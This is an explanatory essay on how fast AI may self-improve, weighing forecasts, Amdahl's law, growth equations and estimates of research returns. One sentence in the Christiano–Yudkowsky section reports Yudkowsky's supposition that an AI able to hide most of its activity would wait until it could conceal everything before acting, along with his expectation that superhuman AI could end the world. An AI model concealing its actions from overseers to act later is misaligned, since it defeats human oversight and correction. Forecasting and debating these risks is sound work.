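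Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best human experts in every field by 2030.

Patel was impressed by how quickly AI had improved at mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize.

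The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful mathematical questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to do either. He also thinks this limitation matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians mostly want understanding, and a theorem may be valuable mainly for the ideas it leads to. AI companies want training methods that work, whether or not anyone can explain why. An AI that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore be more useful to them than to mathematicians.

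Patel's example is the transformer, the network design that most language models have used since 2017. Its central mechanism was already known, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the whole design two years earlier.

This argument requires AI research to have a reliable score, as mathematics does. Cindy Wu objected that most of the difficulty lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that an AI can't cheat. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered her by proposing to measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also suggested testing whether an AI trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He expects good AI researchers to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. OpenAI released those models about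 six years apart, so his forecast falls between Davidson and Houlden's figures of three and ten years.

AI research may progress more slowly than mathematics even if AI becomes equally good at both. Both fields have problems with a clear score, and AI has improved very quickly at such problems. But a computer can check a proof with little computation, and a valid proof stays valid. Testing a new training method uses many chips for hours or weeks, and a method that works on small models may fail on large ones, as one did in Anthropic's supervision experiment.

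Other well-informed people are less confident than Patel. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a discussion between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent and Erdil at about 20 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but both agreed that the world needs a plan even if the chance is only about 20 per cent.

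### When people still do part of the work

The main objection to all these forecasts is that speeding up one part of a job leaves the other parts as slow as before. By Amdahl's law, if AI does a share p of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed, the whole job goes 1/(1 − p) times faster.

| Share of the work that becomes instant | Speed of the whole |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 times |
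| 75 per cent | 4 times |
| 90 per cent | 10 times |
| 98 per cent | 50 times |

If AI did half of a company's research instantly, the research would only go twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. In practice, AI would also need time to do its share. If it did 90 per cent of the work ten times faster than people, the whole would go only about five times faster. Research also includes waiting for experiments to finish, and a cleverer researcher can shorten that wait only by running fewer or smaller experiments.

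At Anthropic, Claude already produces code so quickly that human review has become a bottleneck. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects such bottlenecks to last. He thinks AI will take over every task that people understand well enough to specify, while people keep the essential, hard-to-specify work in between. He notes that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release new products only moderately faster.

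The objection is strong against a takeoff within days but weaker against years of progress in months. Even if people kept a tenth of the work, research could run at up to ten times its usual pace, completing ten years of work in one. If software supplies half of normal progress, Davidson and Houlden's three years of progress in one year would require about 83 per cent of software research to become instant, and their ten years of progress in one year would require 95 per cent.

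Favaro and Clark accept the arithmetic but think the human share is already small. They put choosing the direction at a single-digit percentage of the work and say most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI is good at. If people kept only 5 per cent of the work and everything else became instant, research would go 20 times faster. But Narayanan's software teams found that AI can write nearly all the code without doing nearly all the work.

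They also expect the human share to shrink, because AI is getting better at research judgement. Anthropic asked Claude what to do next at 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course, without showing it what happened afterwards. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, compared the answers. It preferred the suggestion of the best model from November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64 per cent. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude is therefore getting better at spotting poor decisions but is still far from matching researchers when they choose well.

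A final reply is that each speed-up makes the next one come sooner. Suppose AI has made half of the research instant, so that progress runs at twice its old pace, and that each halving of the remaining human share requires a year of progress at the old pace. The first halving would take six months. Progress would then run at four times the old pace, so the second would take three months and the third six weeks. The human share would shrink to almost nothing within a year. But the last parts to automate are probably the hardest. If each halving instead required twice as much progress as the one before, each would take six months, and the pace of research would double twice a year.

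## The case for a gradual change, or none

Some people who reject a sudden takeoff still expect AI to transform the world within a few years, but through continuous change rather than one jump. Others expect no runaway at all, or a transition that takes decades. People often call both views gradual, but evidence that change will be continuous is not evidence that it will be slow.

### Christiano's slow takeoff

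In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent today. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would be far faster than any world growth on record.

Christiano argues that somebody will build slightly worse AI before anybody builds superhuman AI, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build. That earlier AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power as superhuman AI would. Superhuman AI would therefore arrive in a world where companies, laboratories and armies already used its predecessors, and a small team starting from nothing could not overtake everyone else.

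AI Impacts checked how often past growth was gradual in this sense by looking for periods when world output doubled without having first doubled over an interval four times as long. The only apparent exceptions were between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BC. By this measure, even the Industrial Revolution was gradual. But estimates of output in 4000 BC are little better than guesses, and both exceptions fall in the period when farming spread, which is one of Hanson's switches between growth modes. Someone who expects AI to resemble farming more than steam power could use the same data to argue for an abrupt change.

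Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay. Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse system nearly always comes first, but denied that it must have nearly as much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost critical but useless as a source of power. DeepMind's AlphaFold came before AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins well enough to start replacing other methods. Yudkowsky also thought that an AI's incentives could change abruptly while its abilities rose smoothly. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what it was doing would have reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting.

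Yudkowsky expected little economic warning in any case. He thought world output would stay on trend until superhuman AI abruptly ended the world, because regulation and habit hold back weaker systems. He noted that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy accounts for the rest of the time it takes, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly affect output.

Returning to the comparison with apes, Yudkowsky answered Christiano that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change to an ape's brain produced a mind that could master a huge range of new subjects. This is a fair point, but it doesn't show whether AI designers will find a change like that before weaker systems have spread through the economy.

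Since 2021 companies have sold successive generations of language models, each somewhat better than the last, much as Christiano expected. But world output is still growing at about the same rate as before, as Yudkowsky expected.

Output might not show a gradual takeoff until very late. In a comment on the forum post *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano worked through a simple case in which AI can replace people at any task, so that total output is just what people produce plus what AI produces. If AI's output triples every year and people's stays at 100, the totals look like this:

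| Year | People's output | AI's output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 100 | 4 | 104 |
| 3 | 100 | 11 | 111 |
| 4 | 100 | 33 | 133 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 6 | 100 | 300 | 400 |

Total output almost doubles in the four years from year 1 to year 5, then doubles again in a single year. If people's own output also grew a little, the total would fully double in those four years, so AI output tripling every year is roughly the boundary between a slow takeoff and a fast one. In year 3, two years before the economy starts to double annually, AI accounts for only a tenth of it.

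Christiano thought that AI's output was growing more than threefold a year. He raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent, but nearly all of the increase was in cases close to the boundary between fast and slow, and he put the probability of a sudden jump below 10 per cent. He still leaned towards a slow takeoff, mainly because people and AI get more done together than separately. Early AI systems therefore add more to output than the table suggests, and growth starts to rise sooner. He thought the best test was how much money AI earns before it becomes transformative. Tens of trillions of dollars a year would make a slow takeoff very likely, while tens or hundreds of billions would leave the question open.

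Christiano has since come to think superintelligence could arrive much sooner. In a November 2026 interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow down. World output cannot complete a four-year doubling by then at anything like its present growth rate. If such a system doubled the economy soon afterwards, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's definition. It would count as slow only if superhuman AI needed several years to build the factories and robots that much of output depends on. Because the definition is based on economic growth, a takeoff can count as slow even when AI itself improves very quickly.

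A continuous takeoff could still be quick. Using a model, Tom Davidson forecasts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and will be significantly superhuman within another year. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

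### Kurzweil's merger and Altman's gentle singularity

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and keep accelerating until people and computers essentially merged around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). Vinge counted this as a soft takeoff and thought people might disagree even about when such a transition began and ended.

Kurzweil and Vinge describe much the same sequence of events but apply the term "singularity" to different points in it. Kurzweil means the merger of humans with AI, which he expects in 2045. Under Vinge's definition, the singularity would come when AI first surpassed people, presumably not long after 2029, when Kurzweil expects human-level AI, and the next decade and a half would already be post-human. The 2029 date seemed bold in 2005 and is now fairly conventional. That does little to support the 2045 date, because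 a merger requires connecting brains to computers, and brain implants have improved far more slowly than AI.

Sam Altman went further than Kurzweil in June 2025, when he wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started". His forecast relies on several feedback loops running at once. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* summarises how AI speeds up research, which leads to better AI and robots, which build the infrastructure for still more powerful AI. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims "ChatGPT is already more powerful than any human who has ever lived"* quotes his post about the essay, in which he said that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly".

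These are mostly the same loops that other people expect to produce an explosion. Altman calls the experience of living through the change gentle because people get used to each advance before the next one comes. Steady exponential growth feels like this at any speed, so the feeling doesn't show how fast AI is improving. If AI's abilities double every year, last year's AI always looks half as good as today's, and no year stands out. The same would be true of months if they doubled every month. The blogger Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accused Altman of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it will not be. Altman doesn't seem to expect a long wait for superintelligence. According to Fortune, he said in July 2026 that he had begun to think about what comes after it, for the first time in more than a decade.

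### Thorstad's objections to an explosion

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the claim that self-improving AI will then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Vinge's definition of the singularity requires less than that. A machine that surpassed every person by a modest margin and then improved slowly would bring about Vinge's singularity without contradicting Thorstad.

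Thorstad first argues that anyone who predicts very fast growth through many orders of magnitude needs unusually strong evidence, because such growth is rare. He gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted past population figures with a curve that had a finite-time singularity, reaching infinity in 2026. The population is now about 8 billion, and its growth rate is lower than it was in 1960.

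The example of population growth is a good warning against predicting a singularity from the shape of a curve. But that growth slowed largely because people chose to have smaller families, not because they ran out of food. The closest parallel in AI would be a decision to stop, which Chalmers also thought was the most likely way for an intelligence explosion to fail.

Some mathematical work supports Thorstad on this point. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time one AI system takes to help produce its successor would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. The paper also describes kinds of growth that are faster than exponential but never reach infinity, and these would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

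Thorstad next objects that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Chip makers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts about every two years, but the research effort behind each doubling grew eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem and not from whoever is working on it.

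The figures for chips favour an explosion. The eighteenfold increase in research effort amounts to about four doublings, and transistor counts doubled about 21 times in the same 43 years, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of the transistor count. If AI systems did all the research, and the amount they did rose in step with the transistor count, effort would grow much faster than difficulty and each doubling would come sooner than the last. The growing difficulty of finding ideas would therefore prevent an explosion only if it outpaced the growth in research.

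Thorstad used the same eighteenfold figure against Bostrom, who had assumed that computing improved under roughly constant effort. Thorstad is right that the effort was not constant, but the correction is too small to remove the acceleration from Bostrom's model. Removing it requires Thorstad's further claim that better chips don't make AI proportionally more intelligent.

Thorstad supports that claim with work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, performance improved only linearly as computing power grew exponentially. Vinge's half-joking law, that software improves with the logarithm of its hardware, describes the same pattern. Thorstad adds that transistor counts grew 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

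This is his best objection, but it depends on the choice of scale. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, on which each 400-point gain multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gains points at a steady rate therefore improves its odds of winning exponentially. Neither Elo ratings nor odds are obviously the right measure of intelligence, so a straight line on one of them is weak evidence that intelligence is growing steadily.

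Thorstad also asked his opponents for a measure of performance that had grown exponentially, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had offered a plausible one. One now exists, the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, which has been doubling every few months. It is flawed, but it measures performance rather than hardware.

His remaining objections concern bottlenecks and physics. The bottleneck objection is Amdahl's law again, which is a strong argument against enormous speed-ups but still allows years of progress in months. Physics does limit hardware, since transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together produces heat that is hard to remove. However, *Three types of intelligence explosion* estimates that effective compute, which counts better software as well as more and better chips, could grow by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude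 before reaching physical limits. Those limits would eventually end an explosion, but perhaps long after AI had surpassed people.

Thorstad is most convincing when he criticizes his opponents' arguments. He replies that Chalmers's example of Turing comes from a single moment, the very start of computing, when all the easy discoveries had yet to be made. It therefore cannot show that small differences between designers will matter as much after many rounds of improvement. He also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing without being able to design a computer. If so, greater intelligence does not always bring a greater ability to design intelligent machines.

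### Normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for a transition of decades in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the Internet, which changed nearly everything, but slowly. They distinguish between improving AI methods, turning those methods into useful products, and changing how people and organisations operate, which takes years. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but they gained little until they rebuilt their factories around the motors decades later. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

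They also think people owe their power over the world mainly to technology, not biology. AI would then be one more tool that makes people more powerful, and they would spend more of their work directing and controlling it. Narayanan's later remarks about software teams still needing engineers fit this view. The experiments on mixed teams fit it less well, because people often made a stronger AI's answers worse.

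The argument about adoption applies well to hospitals and schools, but much less to an AI company, which can use AI in its own research without waiting for them. Patel concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. GPT-6, he says, can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. But he argues that narrow progress in AI research produces general progress. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it also proved good at predicting text of every kind and generating images. They used school mathematics and simple programming to develop reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and these models also became useful elsewhere.

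Patel's examples show that a method can spread to new subjects quickly once it exists, but not that hospitals will adopt it quickly. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy, one company could build a superhuman AI while most of the economy is still adapting to earlier models.

### Naam's and Erdil's estimates

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he calculates from the best available data that this feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

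An explosion requires each gain in AI's abilities to produce another at least as large. Suppose instead, as a rough illustration, that each gain leads to a further gain between a tenth and a fifth as large. The chain would die out after adding between 11 and 25 per cent to the original gain. AI would speed up its own development a little, but most of the progress would still have to come from people, money and chips.

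Naam also argued, in September 2026, that keeping up the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources and that developers may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He saw no signs of a runaway acceleration, but later evidence counts against that claim. In 2025, training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, showed no apparent break in its trend. METR calculates from figures OpenAI published in November 2026 that it has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026. METR also estimates that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed.

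A faster pace doesn't refute Naam's estimate of the feedback, however. AI tools could double the speed of research once and then add little more. Progress would then be faster but would not keep accelerating. Naam says he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he asks for better data. He also doesn't expect AI to stall. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog and is agnostic about the explosion, thinks the AI of 2040 will look godlike whether or not one happens.

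Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that software improvements alone could produce an intelligence explosion. In the November 2026 discussion published by Patel, he said the feedback would have to continue through many orders of magnitude while the supply of chips and real data stayed roughly fixed, and produce something like ten years of progress in six months. He gave this a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years and said the evidence did not justify a higher estimate.

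Erdil's forecast is not very sceptical by most standards. Davidson and Houlden gave only about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years of AI progress in a single year, even if AI research had already been automated. Erdil's range of probabilities is nearly as high for an even faster pace, and he allows only three years for everything that has to come first. For 2027, he predicts AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and robots that fold laundry at about human speed.

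Kokotajlo replied that today's limitations, such as the enormous amount of data AI needs to learn, would disappear quickly once AI had automated the research and progress accelerated. That may be true, but it can't persuade Erdil, who doubts that progress would accelerate so much. They could test part of the disagreement before AI automates the research, by checking whether AI systems learn new skills from much less data each year while compute stays the same.

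### How Vinge thought failure would look

Vinge himself described what people would see if no singularity were coming. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) called one scenario "Legacy Software Forever", in which hardware stops improving, either because engineers run out of ideas or because programmers cannot manage software beyond a certain complexity. In his notes for the 2007 lecture *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he called the same period the Age of Failed Dreams. He pictured nerds in old people's homes in 2040, wandering about and asking where the Singularity was. Erdil's median date for full automation is also 2040.

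The main cause of failure in these scenarios is that nobody works out how to write the software. Projects that try to use the growing power of hardware fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can hide the failures. But large language models, which are among the biggest attempts ever made to turn extra hardware into better software, have mostly succeeded.

Another sign would be that creating software remains the work of software engineers. This is partly true in 2026. AI writes most of the code at some leading companies, but engineers still decide what to build and check the results. Vinge also expected spectacular failures in projects for total automation, such as a bug in an automatic air traffic system that could bring a dozen aircraft to the same point in the sky. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities, but human controllers still direct air traffic.

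In 1993 Vinge worried that engineers might fail to automate chip design and that hardware would then level off. Design software has long done most of the work of placing and connecting the billions of transistors on a chip, and Google has used machine learning to lay out parts of its AI chips. People still choose the overall design and take responsibility for it, but hardware has kept improving without full automation.

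The levelling trends are harder to judge. Vinge thought that once programmers could no longer make use of better hardware, demand would fall and manufacturers would slow down even without any physical barrier. Transistors are shrinking more slowly, but mainly because of cost and physics, and AI companies are competing for a limited supply of advanced chips.

Vinge expected that if the singularity failed to happen, simple, regular structures such as memory and signal-processing circuits would go on improving longest. He thought they would give people superb entertainment but "nothing transcendental". Yet today's AI runs on chips that consist largely of such structures, with huge numbers of identical circuits that multiply and add, and a lot of memory beside them. Neural networks need little other hardware.

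In his April 2005 talk, he also said he expected that near a singularity, programming would partly become training and teaching, and programs would waste far more computing power than the worst programs of 2005, for reasons nobody could easily find. This fairly accurately describes how developers now build AI. It is weaker evidence for a singularity than it sounds, because developers would train their systems the same way whether AI went on to surpass people or levelled off as a very useful tool.

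## Does each advance in AI make the next one easier or harder?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave an informal rule for the speed of a takeoff. The rate at which a system's intelligence improves equals the effort that people and machines put into improving it, divided by the difficulty of doing so. The difficulty tends to rise as the system gets better, because researchers usually find the easy improvements first. But a more capable AI can also do more of the research, so the next advance can come sooner even if it is harder to find.

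### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones put the same trade-off into mathematics in 1995, in a model of how research drives economic growth. Applied to AI, the equation is:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is research labour, roughly the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

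The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. Economists usually expect λ to be lower, because people working on the same problem at the same time duplicate one another's results. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by about 52 per cent.

The exponent β (beta) shows how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in Thorstad's pond where the easiest fish go first. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

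growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

This is Bostrom's rule again, with L^λ as the effort and A^β as the difficulty. If the number of researchers stays the same and β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 41 per cent longer than the one before. To keep up the pace, the field has to keep adding researchers. Jones suggested that population growth had supplied them for technology as a whole.

An AI workforce can grow without hiring. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord replaces L with C × A, where C is the compute available for research. The same chips can run more copies of a more efficient AI, so every gain in efficiency is also a gain in labour. The equation becomes:

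dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

With a fixed stock of chips, growth accelerates if the exponent of A is greater than 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. Equivalently, the return to research, r = λ/β, must be greater than 1. Here r is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is exactly 1, efficiency doubles at a steady pace, and if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

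Some papers use r for λ/β, while Ord uses it for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, but they usually differ otherwise. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, λ/β is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5.

Ord also points out that this equation describes a growing number of AI researchers, none cleverer than the first, which isn't really an intelligence explosion. He considers the equation something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent. On the other hand, it assumes every improvement takes effect at once, with no generation time.

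### A worked example

Suppose AI takes over the research and λ is 0.6. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which is about 93 per cent as long if β is 0.5 and about 111 per cent as long if β is 0.75.

| Doubling | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | Constant rate (r = 1) | β = 0.75 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 months | 6 months | 6.0 months |
| Second | 5.6 | 6 | 6.7 |
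| Third | 5.2 | 6 | 7.4 |
| Fourth | 4.9 | 6 | 8.2 |
| Fifth | 4.5 | 6 | 9.1 |
| Total | 26 months | 30 months | 37 months |

The first case reaches a finite-time singularity about seven and a half years after the start, but progress accelerates gradually for a long time. Efficiency has to double ten times, a thousandfold gain, before doublings come twice as fast as at the start. After the first two doublings, the accelerating case is only about a month ahead of the slowing one, so the two would be hard to tell apart from early measurements.

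Much higher values of r imply much sharper acceleration. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson start with a doubling time of one month and ignore duplicated work, which amounts to setting λ at 1. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and 4.8 days. The acceleration also depends on λ. With the same r but λ at 0.6, each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the last instead of 63 per cent.

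Progress is also quite fast in Eth and Davidson's example of a fizzle. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, but efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They think this might be similar to the present yearly rate of progress, which includes gains from more and better chips. So even though progress can't run away on fixed hardware when r is below 1, it could still be very rapid for a year after AI takes over the research.

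### Estimates of the return to research

Economists can estimate r from research that people have already done. If research effort and efficiency have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

The best-known estimates come from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who reported in 2020 that ideas were getting harder to find in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. For the US economy as a whole, they put r, the return to research, at about 0.32, which means that doubling productivity takes nearly nine times as much research. Between 1948 and 2014, research effort grew by 5.15 per cent a year, while productivity grew by only 1.41 per cent.

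If r were as low for AI software as it is for the whole economy, a software intelligence explosion would be impossible. But r can stay well above 1 even as ideas get harder to find, as happened with chips, where r was about 5.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, criticised the figure for the economy and made their own estimates for several kinds of software. They argued that research effort and productivity rose almost in step, so 66 years of data are about as useful as three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. The data could not even rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra research made no difference. Few people believe that, so the result mainly shows how little such data can establish.

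For software, Erdil and colleagues estimated these returns:

| Field | Period | Best estimate of r | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chess program Stockfish | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| SAT solvers, which solve logic puzzles | 1997–2018 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

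The chess estimate has the best data behind it. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes on a public platform, so Erdil and colleagues could measure effort by the number of tests a day. The range in the table follows from their standard error of 0.15. Dividing the 55 per cent annual growth in efficiency by the 23 per cent annual growth in testing would have given an r of 2.4, almost three times their more careful estimate.

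For the other four fields, the researchers had only an average rate of improvement over the whole period, and they measured effort by the number of people publishing papers. They also had to start from an assumption about likely values of r, centred on 1. The ranges are wide as a result, and only the one for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1.

None of these fields is the development of large language models, so Eth and Davidson extrapolated from computer vision, where the estimate of r was 1.4. They argued that r for AI software could be higher for two reasons. Gains from better training combine with gains from other sources, such as better prompting and methods that let a model think faster, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities, which efficiency figures don't fully capture, might raise it by up to another factor of two. This led them to a best guess of roughly 1 to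 4.

They then cut the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made all the past gains with a growing supply of chips for experiments, and a software intelligence explosion would have to happen without that growth.

That final range includes both a fizzle and an explosion, and much of it rests on judgement. The two possible factors of two are guesses. The computer vision data measure how efficiently people could train a system, but the number of AI researchers that a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run them. If there is a best possible program for a given set of chips, r can't stay high for ever, because it must fall to zero as researchers approach that limit. Eth and Davidson see no reason why the limit should lie just above human ability, but nobody has measured how far away it is.

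### Feedback while people still do some of the research

Setting L equal to C × A assumes that AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) built a model that also covers the present, when people still do much of it. The nine economists, led by Tom Cunningham of METR, looked for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster without any growth in staff or compute from outside. This doesn't require any quantity to become infinite or AI to do everything.

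The feedback in their model has three steps:

1. More research effort raises algorithmic efficiency.
2. Higher efficiency makes the next AI more capable, for the same amount of training compute.
3. A more capable AI adds to research effort.

Economists call the strength of each step its elasticity, the percentage by which the output changes when the input changes by 1 per cent. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the whole loop. As in Naam's calculation, the gains die away if this product is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. The first elasticity is the return to research, r. To estimate the other two, Cunningham and colleagues needed a measure of how capable an AI is.

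### The Epoch Capabilities Index

They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The research group Epoch AI publishes the index, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes its method. AI developers compare models on standard sets of tasks called benchmarks. Each benchmark is useful only for a while, because weak models all score near zero on a hard one and strong models all score near 100 per cent on an easy one. That makes it difficult to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026.

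The method gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness α, and assumes that

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A computer then looks for the values that best fit all the known results at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They did not tell the program when anyone had released a model or how much compute it had used, but the capability of the best models still came out rising in a roughly straight line over time.

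The zero point and unit size of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, when the index came out, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the length of tasks AI could complete, as measured by METR.

A single score leaves out a lot about what a model can do. Ho and colleagues found that some Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicted, and worse on one that uses images. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the value of a point depends on the test designers' assumptions, so going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same improvement as going from 115 to 130.

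The arbitrary size of a point does not affect the loop, however. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the points gained from a given rise in efficiency by the research effort gained per point, so the points cancel out. A more serious problem is that the index covers many abilities that have little to do with AI research. A model could gain several points without becoming much more useful to a laboratory, or become much more useful while gaining few points.

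### The calculation

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the return to research, r, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Algorithmic efficiency had been tripling each year, and research staff and the supply of chips for experiments had been growing at roughly the same rate, so r was about 1.

For the second step, they used the relation between training compute and the index, which rises by about 4.5 points each time compute doubles. They assumed that doubling efficiency has the same effect.

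Nobody has measured the third elasticity, so they calculated how large it would have to be. Suppose researchers double algorithmic efficiency and the index rises by 4.5 points. If r is 1, efficiency will double again as quickly only if research effort has also doubled. Each point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent, or nearer 17 per cent if the increases compound. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's researchers as a whole about 15 per cent more productive.

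To estimate how much each point adds to engineers' productivity, they looked at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, together with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It was not clear then that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in a 2026 survey Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken almost a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

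On these figures, the strength of the loop is about 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself. But in their model, with a loop of this strength, growth in staff and chips would still eventually produce progress about 2.3 times as fast as it would without the feedback. Naam's estimate implies a boost of no more than 25%.

### How far the inputs could be wrong

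The authors call this calculation very rough. Changing one input at a time shows how much the result depends on each input. Acceleration sustains itself if the number in the second column is above 1.

| Assumption | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| As published: a fourfold gain in productivity, r = 1 | 0.56 |
| A twofold gain in productivity | 0.28 |
| A fourfold gain that affects only a third of research effort | 0.19 |
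| Efficiency rises tenfold a year, so r = 2.1 | 1.18 |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.13 |

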